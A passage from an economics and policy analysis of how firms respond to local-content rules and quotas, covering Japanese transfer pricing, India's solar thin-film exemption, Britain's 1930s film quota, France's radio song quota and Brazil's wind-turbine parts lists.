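An origin rule can therefore limit tax avoidance even if no one designed it to. Mukunoki and Okoshi show that the extra tax revenue can turn a trade agreement that would have harmed its members into one that benefits them. When the high-tax country's rate is fairly low, there is less revenue to recover, and the origin rule can make the members worse off.

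This makes a fall in import prices harder to interpret. In the 40% row, the affiliate charges $60 for a motor that an independent firm sells for $45, which is still too high but closer to the market price than the $80 the company would otherwise have chosen. In the 70% row, the price falls well below the market price. The lower prices that Abe and colleagues found could have moved closer to the market price or fallen below it, depending on where each firm started.

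The two motives can also reinforce each other. *Tax-Motivated Transfer Pricing and Country-by-Country Reporting* (Hasegawa, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2026) covers exports by Japanese multinationals from 2014 to 2019, when Japan's corporate tax rate was between 30.6% and 35.6% and China's standard rate was 25%. A Japanese parent therefore had a tax reason to sell parts cheaply to its Chinese factory, and the lower price would also have raised the regional content of the factory's exports.

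Hasegawa and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point in the tax gap lowered related-party export prices by 0.13% relative to other prices. The estimate is only weakly significant, and most earlier studies found effects between 0.22% and 0.65%. At 0.13% per point, a gap of 6 to 11 points, as between Japan and China, would lower prices by about 1%. The first pump company needed to cut the price of its motor by just over 3% for the pump to qualify, so an average tax-driven cut would not have been enough. But a company can concentrate its price cuts on products that are close to the minimum, so the average probably understates how much it would cut prices for a particular product.

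### Checking a price that no outsider pays

Tax authorities limit these adjustments with the arm's-length principle, which requires a company to price trade between its branches as independent firms would price a comparable transaction. If it doesn't, the authority recalculates its taxable profit as though it had. The OECD publishes guidelines on applying the principle. They are not binding law in Japan, but Legal 500's *Japan* reports that Japanese courts give them significant weight, as they did in a 2015 case involving Honda.

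Customs authorities separately check the price, normally starting from the invoice. When the buyer and seller are related, they ask whether the relationship influenced the price. If they reject it, they use other methods, such as working back from the importer's resale price. In an example from Trade Treasury Payments, a trade finance publication, a company's invoice prices varied without any link to production costs or resale prices. Customs revalued three years of imports and charged €1.2 million in additional duty, plus interest.

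An arm's-length price is usually a range. If independent firms pay between $58 and $65 for motors like the pump company's, both $62 and $60 are defensible, and lowering the price from $62 to $60 is favourable accounting. The authorities would probably adjust a price of $45. If the invoice shows $60 and the factory secretly pays the other $2 separately, the company is reporting falsely.

This works best for standard goods that many firms buy and sell. Car parts are often made for one model, so officials may have no independent buyer's price to compare. Hasegawa and colleagues also found larger price shifts in the Japanese data for products that a firm exported to a country only once a year. Prices of these products fell by 0.29% for each point of tax gap, more than twice the average. They suggest that such products tend to be specialised, which gives the company more freedom to choose a price.

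In 2016 Japan began to require multinationals with annual revenue of at least 100 billion yen to report their profits, taxes and employees country by country. Hasegawa and colleagues found no sign that this reduced transfer mispricing, and prices at the covered firms became more sensitive to tax differences. One possible reason is that closer scrutiny raised the cost of shifting profits in general, so companies concentrated on countries like Japan, where shifting saved the most tax.

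The authorities' different interests may be an even bigger problem. When the first pump company lowers the price of its motor from $62 to $60, the Chinese tax office gains $2 of taxable profit and has no reason to object. The Japanese tax office loses the same $2, and Chinese customs may lose a few cents in duty. Thai customs loses $10 on every pump, but the motor never crossed its border as a separate import, and the records that would show its proper price are in China and Japan.

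Even within one country, tax and customs officials have rarely worked together on this, according to Mukunoki and Okoshi, though the World Customs Organization has been encouraging them to share data. Customs priorities also differ between countries. National Law Review's *Transfer Pricing Rousing Customs Authorities to Action* describes Korean customs as checking claims of origin, while Chinese customs concentrated on valuation and transfer pricing. To catch an underpriced motor in an origin claim, officials would need to check both the claim and the transfer price.

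### From a pattern to a particular firm

Customs data can reveal a pattern that no single company's accounts would show. Hasegawa and colleagues compared firms that had an affiliate in the destination country with firms that did not, using more than two million observations, each covering one firm's exports of one product to one country in one year. They compared prices for the same product, destination and year, so a general fall in the price of pumps in Thailand could not be mistaken for manipulation. Using South African customs records, Wier (2018) similarly found that multinationals shifted taxable profits to low-tax countries by departing from arm's-length prices.

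But the measurements are rough. The Japanese records do not show whether the buyer was an affiliate, so Hasegawa and colleagues assumed the buyer was one whenever the exporter owned an affiliate in that country. A firm's price is therefore often an average of what it charged its affiliate and outsiders. They calculated prices by dividing value by quantity, so a change in quality can look like a change in price. Swenson's data distinguished between types of ownership but did not show which carmakers had met the 60% requirement.

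Better data would still not show why a firm chose a price. Eden (2018) distinguishes ordinary transfer pricing from transfer price manipulation, in which a company sets a price above or below opportunity cost to get around government controls or exploit differences between countries. Companies also use internal prices to coordinate their branches and reward managers. *Wake Not a Sleeping Lion* (Mukunoki and Okoshi, 2025) adds a competitive motive. In its model, a company that relocates production of its inputs because of an origin rule may then use transfer prices to strengthen its position against rivals instead of to avoid tax.

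So if the motor's price falls from $62 to $60 just before the pump company first claims the Thai exemption, an auditor has good reason to ask why. To find out, the auditor would need records that only the company has, such as the motor's production costs, quotes from other suppliers, and whatever its managers wrote when they changed the price.

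## Solar panels in India: a rule that left out one technology

A buyer can also avoid a content rule without adjusting any price or account, by choosing a product that the rule doesn't cover. Indian solar developers had such a product from the start. The government launched its National Solar Mission in January 2010 to build 20 gigawatts (GW) of solar power by 2022 and make India a major manufacturer of solar equipment. In Phase I, which began that year, it auctioned contracts for about 500 megawatts (MW) of solar panel projects in two batches. The developers that asked the lowest prices for their electricity won, and some of them had to use Indian panels.

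### The exemption

Manufacturers make crystalline silicon panels by slicing purified silicon into wafers, turning each wafer into a cell that produces current, and wiring the cells into a panel, also called a module. They make thin-film panels by depositing a very thin layer of light-absorbing material, such as cadmium telluride, directly on glass or another backing.

According to the WTO Appellate Body's *India – Certain Measures Relating to Solar Cells and Solar Modules* (2016), first-batch projects that used crystalline silicon needed Indian modules, but the cells inside could be foreign. A factory could therefore make a compliant panel by wiring together imported cells, much as a car engine could count as local despite its foreign parts. The second batch required Indian cells as well. Neither batch restricted thin film, so the required local share of these parts was 100% for crystalline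 silicon and zero for thin film.

The government waived the rule for thin film because India had few factories that made it, according to ESMAP's *Paving the Way for a Transformational Future* (2013), a World Bank study that India's solar ministry had requested. Applying the rule to thin film would have nearly banned it from the auctions. The state of Madhya Pradesh included the same exemption in its own solar programme.

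### What developers bought

Two sources report what developers chose. ESMAP gives thin film's share directly. The solar minister, Piyush Goyal, told parliament how much capacity used imported modules, in a written answer published as the Lok Sabha's *Procurement Policy for Solar Power Projects* (2014). That figure nearly equals thin film's capacity. Silicon projects had to use Indian modules, so all imported modules were thin film, apart from a rare type that concentrates sunlight on small cells.

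| Market | Rule for silicon panels | Thin-film share (ESMAP) | Imported share (Lok Sabha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2011 | varied by country | 11% to 13% | – |
| Gujarat's state programme | none | 49.8% | – |
| Phase I, first batch | Indian modules | 55% | 50% |
| Phase I, second batch | Indian modules and cells | 75% | about 79% |

The Gujarat figure covers 493 MW and comes from RESolve, a consultancy. The two counts for Phase I differ slightly, probably because Goyal counted completed projects at the end of 2014, while ESMAP was writing when developers were still building the second batch. ESMAP puts thin film at close to 70% for all of Phase I.

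Comparing these figures with the world market suggests that the exemption raised thin film's share about sixfold. The environmental group NRDC concluded that the rule had not been effective, based on thin film's dominance and talks with the industry. It called the exemption an unintended weakness that conflicted with the Mission's stated aim of not favouring any technology. But developers in Gujarat, who could buy any panel from anywhere, still chose thin film half the time, so something other than the exemption made it popular in India.

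### Loans, heat and prices

Cheap American loans were one reason. The US Export-Import Bank, a government agency, lends to foreign buyers of American goods. ESMAP found that export credit agencies, led by the American bank, supplied the largest share of debt in Phase I. Foreign loans could run for 15 years or longer, some at less than 5% interest, and American thin-film makers offered them with their panels.

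Such a loan could save a developer a lot of money. On $10 million borrowed for 15 years, a developer would pay about $963,000 a year at 5%, compared with about $1,468,000 if an Indian bank charged 12%. The foreign loan was also riskier, since the developer earned rupees and owed dollars. In this example, the advantage disappears if the price of a dollar in rupees rises by about 6.7% a year. Few developers insured against this, and the rupee fell sharply in 2013.

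Thin film also loses less output than silicon on hot days. ESMAP reproduces a simulation by GTM Research, a market analysis firm, in which cadmium telluride panels generated 11.6% more electricity per unit of rated capacity than standard silicon panels, though heat probably explains only part of the difference. But thin film converted only 11.7% of the sunlight that fell on it, against 14.5% for silicon, so a project needed more land, frames and wiring. Even after allowing for the extra electricity, GTM Research estimated that cadmium telluride had a disadvantage of $0.08, apparently per watt of capacity. ESMAP thought it almost impossible to predict which technology would do better in India in the long run.

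Thin film was once cheaper than silicon, but it lost that advantage in most of the world as silicon panel prices collapsed after 2009. Phase I developers could not benefit fully from the lower prices because the rule kept them from buying finished Chinese silicon panels. ESMAP cites industry estimates that turning cells into a module cost 34 cents per watt in India and 27 cents in China and other Asian countries, and that making the cells cost another 28 cents in India and 19 cents elsewhere. On these figures, the first batch's rule added about 7 cents per watt to the cost of a silicon panel, and the second batch's rule added about 16 cents.

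If imported thin-film and imported silicon panels sold for the same price per watt, thin film's disadvantage of 8 cents would roughly match the extra cost of an Indian silicon panel in the first batch and be half the extra cost in the second. The comparison is rough because the cost estimates date from 2013 and come from different analysts, but it fits what developers did. In the first batch they bought about as much thin film as developers in Gujarat, and in the second they bought far more. The rule had created much of the price gap, so price was not a separate explanation for their choices.

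### How much the exemption explains

Gujarat is a much better comparison than the world market. By March 2013, 88% of the capacity installed under the Mission was in Rajasthan, which borders Gujarat and has a similarly hot climate. Projects in Gujarat also benefited from American export loans. Heat and loans can therefore explain why thin film was more popular in Gujarat than in the rest of the world, but they don't easily explain why it was even more popular in the Mission's second batch.

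The difference from Gujarat is at most 5 percentage points in the first batch and 25 to 29 points in the second. The second figure is probably the best available estimate of the exemption's effect once the rule covered cells, but the true effect could be larger or smaller. Gujarat awarded its first projects before the national auctions, when silicon panels cost more. Without a rule, later developers would probably have bought less thin film than Gujarat's did, which would make the true effect larger. But Gujarat paid a fixed price for electricity, while the average winning bid in the national auctions fell from 12.12 rupees per kilowatt-hour in the first batch to 8.77 in the second. Developers who bid so low may have needed American loans more, regardless of the content rule, which would make the true effect smaller.

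The loans and the exemption also reinforced each other. Export banks tie their loans to imported equipment. A developer in Gujarat could in principle borrow from China's export bank to buy Chinese silicon panels, but developers under Phase I's rule could not, so thin film was the main kind of panel they could still buy with a foreign loan. Ending either the exemption or the loans would probably have reduced thin film's share, so it makes little sense to attribute a fixed number of percentage points to each.

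Not every thin-film purchase was a response to the rule, either. Suppose that, without a rule, developers of 100 MW in the second batch would have bought 50 MW of thin film, as in Gujarat, and 50 MW of imported silicon panels. Under the rule they bought 75 MW of thin film and 25 MW of Indian silicon panels. They would have bought 50 MW of that thin film anyway, so it was not gaming. The rule moved half of the other 50 MW to Indian manufacturers, as intended, and half from imported silicon to imported thin film. Goyal had a point when he told parliament that the policy had won orders for domestic manufacturers, though it won them only about half the orders that would otherwise have gone to imported silicon panels.

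When a rule names one technology, demand moves to the closest substitute it does not name. How much demand moves depends on how good the substitute is and how much the rule adds to the cost of the named product. Thin film was a very close substitute because the government paid for electricity regardless of which kind of panel produced it. Developers could openly report what they had bought and pass an audit, without falsifying invoices or reallocating costs. NAFTA's list of car parts developed a similar gap as cars changed. Chipmakers later designed new chips to fit export limits, but India's developers only had to buy an existing product.

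Indian panel makers struggled mainly because they had depended on exports, which fell steeply as Chinese and Taiwanese competitors expanded. The exemption mattered less. Thin film took close to 70% of Phase I, which left only about 150 MW for Indian silicon modules. But India's factories could make about 2,000 MW a year, so even the full 500 MW would have kept them busy for only three months.

### Closing the gap, and the WTO ruling

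In May 2013 a senior ministry official, Tarun Kapoor, said the next auction would close the loophole, as reported in pv magazine's *Thin film loophole to be closed in India* (2013). The government split that 750 MW auction in half and required developers in one half to use Indian cells and modules, whatever the technology. This reserved 375 MW for Indian manufacturers, about two and a half times what they had received in Phase I, and developers could no longer reduce that amount by switching to thin film. First Solar, an American company that had dominated India's thin-film market, missed out on the reserved projects, according to PV Tech's *India can support its solar manufacturers despite WTO ruling, says government official*.

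The United States had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in February 2013 and extended its complaint to the new auction a year later. In February 2016 a WTO panel found that the requirements in all three rounds illegally discriminated against imported cells and modules. India argued that the requirements fell under an exception for government purchasing. The panel rejected this because the government was buying electricity, and solar panels do not compete with electricity. PV Tech's *US wins WTO trade case against India* (2016) reported that India lost its appeal that September. The ruling had little to do with the thin-film exemption, so extending the rule to every technology had made it harder to avoid without making it any more lawful.

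### What India uses now

India still requires Indian cells and modules in several subsidised programmes, including one for household rooftops. Thin-film panels can now qualify if they are made in India. MNRE's *Domestic Content Requirement (DCR) under Solar PV power projects* (2024), a memorandum from the solar ministry, deals with panels from First Solar's integrated factory in Tamil Nadu, and Mercom India's *First Solar's Thin Film Modules Approved for Use in DCR Solar Projects* confirms that the ministry approved them. First Solar, the leading supplier of the formerly exempt panels, therefore now makes them in India. The content rule is unlikely to be the only reason, since India also subsidises solar factories directly. A government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, gives the budget of one such scheme as 240 billion rupees. China is challenging some of India's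 solar subsidies, and the WTO agreed in June 2026 to set up a dispute panel, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *WTO to Review Chinese Complaint Over India's Solar, IT Measures* (2026).

A second, broader system uses lists of approved factories. Most projects must use panels from one list, and since June 2026 those panels must contain cells from another. Thin-film factories make the cell and the panel in one process, so they have no separate cell to list. MNRE's *Amendment to ALMM Order for Implementation of ALMM for Solar PV cells* (2024) therefore treats thin-film panels as meeting the cell requirement if they come from a listed factory that does the whole process. This accommodates thin-film technology without exempting imports.

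The new system still has exemptions, which depend on the project's date and type. Projects that won competitive auctions generally don't need listed cells if their bids were due by 31 August 2025, according to SolarQuarter's *MNRE Clarifies ALMM List-II Rules, Exemptions And Compliance Timelines For Solar Projects* (2026). The ministry also waived the cell requirement until the end of 2026 for projects that feed surplus power into the grid under net metering and for those that sell directly to large users. IANS's *Govt extends ALMM relief for select solar projects till December* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted to help module makers that don't produce their own cells. For these projects, the rule is roughly what it was for the first batch, when an approved module could contain imported cells.

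The shortage of Indian cells explains much of this leniency. Approved module capacity was 217 GW in August (Ojha 2026, *MNRE adds 12.7GW of solar module capacity to ALMM-I*), while approved cell capacity was only 37.8 GW in October (Ojha 2026, *India's MNRE issues 12th solar cell ALMM revision, capacity reaches 37.8GW*).

Companies could have exploited another gap one step earlier in production, by importing a diffused wafer, which already has the electrical junction that makes a solar cell work, and finishing it in India. PV Tech's *Imported wafers do not meet Indian government's domestic solar cell criteria* reports that the ministry has ruled that such cells do not count as domestic under its subsidised programmes. Companies can still import plain wafers, and Das, in *India's solar PV manufacturing capacity hits 100 GW*, reports that the government think tank NITI Aayog has warned that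 India remains heavily dependent on imported wafers and polysilicon, especially from China.

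## British films and French radio: quotas that counted titles and plays

Hollywood's distributors in 1930s Britain met the British film quota by commissioning the cheapest films that would count. They could not avoid the rule as India's solar developers did, by buying a product it left out, because the quota applied to nearly everything they handled.

In 1926 American films made up 83.5% of the features shown in Britain and British films 4.8%, according to Street's *Financial and Political Aspects of State Intervention in the British Film Industry* (1985). Parliament responded with the Cinematograph Films Act 1927, which set minimum percentages of British films that distributors, then called renters, had to acquire and cinemas had to show. The Act gave producers no subsidy and put no heavy duty on imports.

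The distributors' quota began at 7.5% in the year to March 1929 and rose in steps to 20% by 1936. The cinemas' quota started at 5% and also reached 20%, according to the schedule in the Kinematograph Year Book (1935), a trade annual. Cinemas had the lower quota for most of the period. A minister later explained in Hansard (1944), the record of parliamentary debates, that they would otherwise have had to take every British film on offer.

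### A quota measured in feet

The Act measured the quota in feet of film. A distributor divided the total length of the British films it had acquired in a year by the total length of all the films it had acquired. It also had to reach the required percentage for long films alone, so it could not fill the quota with cartoons and travelogues. A long film was at least 3,000 feet, or about 33 minutes at sound speed.

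Cinemas had to record how often they showed each film. A distributor only had to acquire its British films for rental, and those films counted in full toward its quota even if hardly any cinema booked them.

Suppose a distributor brings in 40 Hollywood features of 7,500 feet each, or 300,000 feet. To meet a quota of 20% of its total footage, it needs 75,000 feet of British film, which is ten features of the same length. An ordinary British sound film cost £12,000 to £20,000, so ten would cost at least £120,000. *10 great quota quickies*, from the British Film Institute, puts the budget of the cheap ones at £1 a foot. Ten of those would cost £75,000 and earn the same credit.

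When a quota counts every unit equally, a firm that only needs to meet the quota will buy the cheapest units. Measuring films in feet corrected for differences in length but not in cost or quality. The trade called the resulting films "quota quickies". Simon Rowson, a film industry statistician, said that American companies often spent as little as £3,000 to £4,000 on a British quota picture, against £50,000 to £100,000 on a Hollywood one. Distributors often set no conditions on cost or quality and paid when the producer delivered the negative.

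The measure could also make a film worse. Street recounts that when Adrian Brunel directed *The Prison Breaker*, the contract stopped the editor from making cuts that would have turned a "terrible" picture into an "acceptable" one. Presumably the distributor did not want to lose footage that counted toward the quota.

### Exactly on the line

The clearest evidence comes from 1934–35, when officials compared the footage each distributor was required to register and the footage it actually registered. The table gives both in thousands of feet.

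| Distributor | Required | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 113 | 113 |
| Paramount | 97 | 98 |
| MGM | 89 | 89 |
| Radio Pictures | 78 | 78 |
| Fox | 69 | 69 |
| Columbia | 68 | 68 |
| First National | 49 | 49 |
| Warner Brothers | 47 | 47 |
| United Artists | 27 | 52 |
| Gaumont-British | 47 | 210 |
| Wardour | 31 | 120 |

The first eight, all under American control, had to register a combined 610,000 feet and registered 611,000, a clear case of what economists call bunching. The last two were British companies that wanted British films for their own sake, and they registered about four times the required amount.

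Quality also differed between British and American distributors. The cinema owners' association gave each film a mark, and officials treated anything over 8 as good. In the year to June 1934, 74% of the British films from the main British distributors scored at least 8, compared with 9% of those from American distributors. United Artists was again the exception, as all of its British films scored at least 8.

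Critics accused the Americans of deliberately giving British films a bad name. But Sam Eckman of MGM told a government committee in 1936 that the best British producers belonged to companies with their own distributors and cinemas, and refused to distribute through MGM. His explanation is partly convincing. United Artists had got good films by signing up British and Dominions and Alexander Korda's London Films, whose *The Private Life of Henry VIII* (1933) cost about £94,000 and earned more than £500,000 on its first world run. But there were too few producers like Korda to supply all nine companies. The rule also gave the other eight little reason to look for one, since they already made their money from Hollywood films.

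No one knows how many quickies there were. Hansard (1935) records that producers in Britain registered 1,017 long films between April 1928 and May 1935, but the minister had no information on what they cost. In the year to March 1933, foreign distributors acquired 84 of the 159 British films registered, and 48 of those did not score above 8. These scores are a rough guide to the number of quickies at best, because a film's quality did not necessarily match its cost.

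Small cinemas suffered most. The big circuits kept the best British films for their own screens, and many independent owners said they had to choose between showing quickies and breaking the law.

### A minimum cost, and extra credit for spending more

By the mid-1930s producers, trade unionists and Rowson all wanted a minimum cost for quota films, with proposals ranging from £10,000 to £15,000. Lord Moyne's 1936 committee rejected the idea because companies could evade a cost test and small producers would find it a burden. It proposed that an independent commission watch each film and judge its merits. The film trade disliked the commission, the Board of Trade did not want to impose one, and the 1938 Act adopted a cost test instead.

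The test counted only labour costs because they were the simplest to calculate. Officials estimated that labour made up about half the cost of a film. To count toward a distributor's quota, a long film needed labour costs of at least £7,500 in total and £1 a foot. The total mattered more for short features, since a 3,000-foot film now needed £2.50 of labour per foot. The shortest quickies therefore lost most of their appeal.

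The Act also gave extra credit for expensive films. A film with labour costs of £22,500 and £3 a foot counted as twice its length, and one with £37,500 and £5 a foot counted three times. A 7,500-foot film could therefore count as 15,000 or 22,500 feet.

| Labour cost | Feet credited | Labour cost per credited foot |
|---|---|---|
| £7,500 | 7,500 | £1.00 |
| £22,499 | 7,500 | £3.00 |
| £22,500 | 15,000 | £1.50 |
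| £37,499 | 15,000 | £2.50 |
| £37,500 | 22,500 | £1.67 |

One more pound of wages could therefore double a film's credit. By replacing a plain count with a weighted one, the Act had created three new notches for producers to aim at. The table also shows that the minimum-cost film still had the lowest cost per foot of credit. The extra credit only offset part of the added cost of a better film, so a distributor would make one if it expected to earn the rest back at the box office.

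A further clause, printed in the Kinematograph Year Book's *Digest of Acts*, limited distributors' reliance on the multiples by requiring the real length of a distributor's quota films to be at least half their credited length. A distributor could fill the whole quota with films that counted double, but needed an ordinary film of the same length for every film that counted three times.

Cost is only a proxy for quality. C.P. Metcalfe, an independent cinema owner, had warned in 1935 that a cost test "would put a premium on extravagance". The Act allowed for this to some extent. Under the text in the Kinematograph Year Book (1939), the Board of Trade could admit a cheap film with special entertainment value. With Parliament's approval, it could also acquire the power to reject a film that met the cost test but had too little entertainment value. A minister admitted in Hansard (1938) that film-makers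 had never had to report their labour costs, so the government had to start collecting the figures from scratch.

### What followed the 1938 Act

The first film registered under the new rules was MGM's *A Yank at Oxford*, with labour costs of £112,000, about three times what it needed for triple credit. On 18 March 1939, when nearly all of the British films in the Act's first year had been registered, a minister gave the total as 92 long films with an average labour cost of £3.25 a foot (Hansard, 1939). He knew of no complaints about their quality. The average is just above the threshold for double credit, but we can't tell from it whether individual films bunched there.

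Producers made 212 films for the distributors' quota in the year to March 1936. The BFI says that production fell by 55% to 103 features after the Act. The cost test was only one cause. Multiple credit reduced the number of films distributors needed, as intended. The Act also cut their quota from 20% to 15% and stopped counting films from the Dominions, such as Australia. A financial crash in 1937 had already driven investors away from British production.

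That crash helps explain the form of the remedy, since the government did not want to finance films itself and hoped that Hollywood would. American companies, supported by their State Department, had lobbied for the multiple credits. British producers complained that the result would be American films made in British studios. *A Yank at Oxford* easily qualified as British, because British workers accounted for 92% of its labour costs after applying the Act's allowance for two foreigners.

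Wartime inflation made it easier to reach a minimum cost fixed in pounds, so in 1944 the government raised the three per-foot figures by 50%. By then studios could not make enough long films to fill even the reduced wartime quota. Hansard records that 940 cinemas had missed their quota the year before, and that the government could not prosecute them because the shortage was beyond the cinemas' control.

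In 1948 the government abolished the distributors' quota and raised the cinemas' quota from 25% to 45%, according to Terra Media's *film registrations and quota*. During the debate, a member of Parliament pointed out that a film just over 3,000 feet long would now qualify with labour costs of £1,500 (Hansard, 1948). Quickies could therefore return, made to fill the cinemas' quota instead of the distributors'.

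### The case for the quickies

Film historians disagree about whether the 1927 Act failed. *Quota Quickies*, a history of the cheap films made under the Act, describes a camp around Rachael Low that held that the Act forced inferior films on cinemas. Later historians replied that British films competed well at home under the Act, and that the cheap ones had merits.

The best evidence in defence of the quota films is the people who learned their trade on them. Michael Powell directed 23 such films in the early 1930s, and David Lean edited several. In 1931 the seven main American distributors bought their 44 quota films from 36 different British producers, many of whom would otherwise have had little work while the industry converted to sound. Brunel wrote that for most British film-makers "it was this or nothing". The technicians' union disputed the value of the training, and told the Moyne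 Committee that crews learned more on ambitious films with leading foreign technicians.

The evidence on audiences is weaker. Cinemas showed far more British film than they had to, 25.5% in 1935 against a requirement of 15%. But that figure covers all British films, including the expensive ones, and the big circuits had their own productions to promote. Bookings suggest a divided market. In 1932–33, 21% of British films reached the highest band, compared with 7% of foreign films, but British films were also more likely to be in the lowest band. Some quickies did well, especially comedies in the north of England. Others did badly, and an American observer wrote in 1934 that smart audiences hissed them and rough ones threw bottles.

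Whether the quickies gamed the quota depends on which of the Act's aims is considered. They employed British crews in British studios, so the quota worked as an employment measure. It was also meant to produce films that would raise Britain's prestige abroad, and most of the quickies added footage without serving that aim.

### French songs on the radio

France's radio quota counts plays. A law passed in 1994 required popular music stations, from January 1996, to play songs in French or a regional language at least 40% of the time, measured by number of plays. Half of these had to be by new artists or be new releases. The regulator counted plays only during the main listening hours, so stations could not meet the quota by playing the required songs in the middle of the night.

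The quota counted every play equally, whether the song was unknown or a hit being played for the hundredth time. Hits were safer for stations, because an unfamiliar song might lose listeners. The requirement for new material did little to prevent repetition, since a recent hit by a famous singer also satisfied it. Stations could therefore reach 40% by playing a few French songs repeatedly, and record producers complained that the quota was doing little for other artists.

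A 2016 law limited how much repetition counts toward the quota. If a station's ten most-played French-language songs account for more than half of its French-language plays, the plays beyond that half don't count. Suppose a station plays 1,000 songs in a week, 400 of them French-language, and ten hits account for 300 of the 400. Only 200 plays of the hits count, so the station's counted share of French-language songs falls from 40% to 30%.

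Broadcasters opposed the proposal, and in September 2015 several private stations stopped observing the quota for a day in protest. They argued that too little new French-language music suited their formats, partly because many French artists now sang in English, and that listeners who disliked the choice could switch to streaming services, which had no quota. The first objection is serious for any content rule, since a quota can exceed the supply, as it had in British cinemas during the war. But it applies more to the 40% quota than to the limit, which a station could satisfy with older songs as long as it still played enough new ones.

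The limit is also less demanding than it sounds. The station in the example could play twenty French songs twenty times each. The top ten would then account for exactly half of the 400 plays, and all of them would count. A station that cared only about the numbers could stop at twenty songs, but no fewer, because with nineteen the top ten always take more than half. The reform gave stations a second number to manage, the share of their top ten. The law also let the regulator accept a lower percentage of French songs from stations that promised more variety, using measures such as the number of different titles and artists they played. A limit on the number of AI chips has the same basic problem if it counts slow and fast chips alike.

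## Wind turbines in Brazil and clean energy in the United States: fixed lists in place of reported costs

A government can also stop relying on percentages that companies calculate from their own figures. Brazil did this for wind turbines in 2012, when it replaced a content percentage with a list of parts and production steps that had to be Brazilian. In 2024 the United States kept a percentage for clean energy projects but let developers calculate it from the regulator's default values instead of their own.

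### Cheap loans for Brazilian turbines

Brazil's first national wind programme began in 2002. It paid wind farms a fixed price for electricity and required 60% of each project's value to be local. At the time, only one manufacturer, the German-owned Wobben, made turbines in Brazil, and it could not meet the demand. *Feito no Brasil?* (Rennkamp and Westin, 2023), which draws on interviews from 2012, links the rule to long delays and high prices.

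From 2009 the Brazilian government bought wind power at auctions that had no content rule. But the national development bank, BNDES, lent money only for turbines that were at least 60% Brazilian by both weight and value. Its loans ran for 16 years at interest rates as low as 6.8%, when the central bank's benchmark rate was 8%, according to *BNDES Shuts $3.5 Billion Wind Market to Five Companies* (Nielsen, 2012). Developers could borrow elsewhere, but few did. Araújo and Willcox, who both worked for BNDES, calculate in *Reflexões críticas sobre a experiência brasileira de política industrial no setor eólico* that the bank supported 74% of the wind capacity built between 2003 and 2015.

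A wind turbine has a tower, a rotor with blades and a hub, and a nacelle, the housing at the top that holds the generator and usually a gearbox. The tower is the heaviest part and the simplest to make. Rennkamp and Westin report that a fully Brazilian tower could by itself make a turbine 40% local.

Suppose a 350-tonne turbine has a 210-tonne tower. If the tower is made in Brazil, the turbine is 60% local by weight and passes the weight test even if everything else is imported. But if the tower accounts for 25% of the cost, the manufacturer still needs another 35 percentage points of local content to pass the value test.

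The easier parts also supplied much of the percentage that test required. Araújo and Willcox put the tower at 23% to 27% of a turbine's cost and the blades and hub at 18% to 25%, for a total of 41% to 52%. BNDES let newcomers start at 40% and reach 60% later, so a manufacturer could pass the first step while importing its generators, gearboxes and electronics. To reach 60%, it also had to make some of the nacelle's contents in Brazil.

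Towers and blades are also hard to ship, which gave manufacturers a reason to make them near the wind farms anyway. Rennkamp and Westin found that Brazilian factories mostly made low- or medium-technology parts, while manufacturers kept importing the most advanced ones. Nobody had to misreport a cost for this to happen, because the percentage gave full credit for parts that many companies would have bought locally even without the rule.

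### What the inspectors found

In June 2012 BNDES inspected turbine makers without warning. Nielsen reports that five companies then lost access to BNDES loans: Vestas, Suzlon, Siemens, Acciona and Fuhrländer. Acciona and Fuhrländer had not yet built factories. The other three had factories but had not reached 40%, according to Elbia Melo, the head of the wind industry association. "Some sites had no employees, no machines, not even guard dogs," she said.

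Accounts of the inspections differ on details. *Mapeamento da Cadeia Produtiva da Indústria Eólica no Brasil*, a 2014 study by Brazil's industry ministry, counts six companies. Recharge, a trade publication, gives the threshold they missed as 60%, presumably because that was the final requirement. It also reports that the decision affected 2 GW of projects, nearly a third of the wind power contracted since 2009.

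Most of these companies seem to have broken promises to build factories, which is different from gaming a percentage. Melo thought a complete supply chain could take eight to ten years to create, and Vestas, Siemens and Suzlon all asked the bank to explain its decision. Rennkamp and Westin describe something closer to gaming, in which some firms imported materials for turbine components, avoided import tax on the finished product and sold imported equipment as local. It is unclear whether these firms lied about where the parts came from or used a generous definition of local manufacture. Competitors that already produced in Brazil, at a higher cost, had pressed the bank to act.

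### A list with dates

In December 2012 BNDES dropped the percentage for wind turbines. Under the new rules, which BNDES (2012) summarised in a statement, manufacturers of turbines with gearboxes had to meet at least three of four conditions by 1 January 2013:

- make the towers in Brazil, using reinforced concrete from Brazil or steel plate that was at least 70% Brazilian
- make the blades in Brazil, in their own plant or a supplier's
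- assemble the nacelle in Brazil, in their own plant
- assemble the hub in Brazil, around a Brazilian casting.

For turbines without a gearbox, manufacturers had to build the generator in Brazil instead of assembling the hub. New requirements followed every six months, and the bank's technicians visited factories to check progress. By January 2016 manufacturers had to complete every stage. The table shows how the rules treated some of the parts that companies were still importing in 2014, according to the industry ministry.

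| Part | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Tower bolts, ladders and other tower interiors | Brazilian from July 2014 |
| Forged rings that join tower sections | At least 60% Brazilian from July 2015 |
| System that turns the blades to suit the wind | Brazilian from July 2015 |
| Generator, gearbox, hub casing, nacelle frame | Manufacturer may make another listed part local instead |
| Main shaft, brakes, power converter | Optional |
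| Control system, permanent magnets, tower doors | Not required |

Araújo and Willcox explain that the bank set early deadlines for parts that Brazilian industry could already make, such as towers. It first required blades to be made in a local factory and later required local materials. It asked for less in the electrical and mechanical systems, where Brazil had little existing industry.

Under the fixed list, a manufacturer could no longer come closer to qualifying for a loan by using a heavier tower or underpricing an imported gearbox. An inspector can see whether a factory makes blades, but needs the company's accounts to check a cost percentage. However, the list kept some percentages, such as the 70% for steel plate, and a company can still assemble a nacelle in Brazil from largely imported machinery.

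Brazil's list therefore probably reduced gaming as well as paperwork. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the list, because BNDES also began to inspect factories regularly. The bank had discovered the empty sites by visiting them, and an empty site fails a percentage rule too.

### Factories, prices and turbines

By 2014, BNDES credited the new rules with 20 new plants, finished or under construction, and with investments in 14 existing ones. Araújo and Willcox later counted more than 100 new companies in the supply chain. But frequent auctions and subsidised loans had created a large market, which would have attracted some factories under almost any content rule. The auctions stopped after 2015 because of Brazil's economic crisis, and by 2018 the industry expected a sharp fall in orders.

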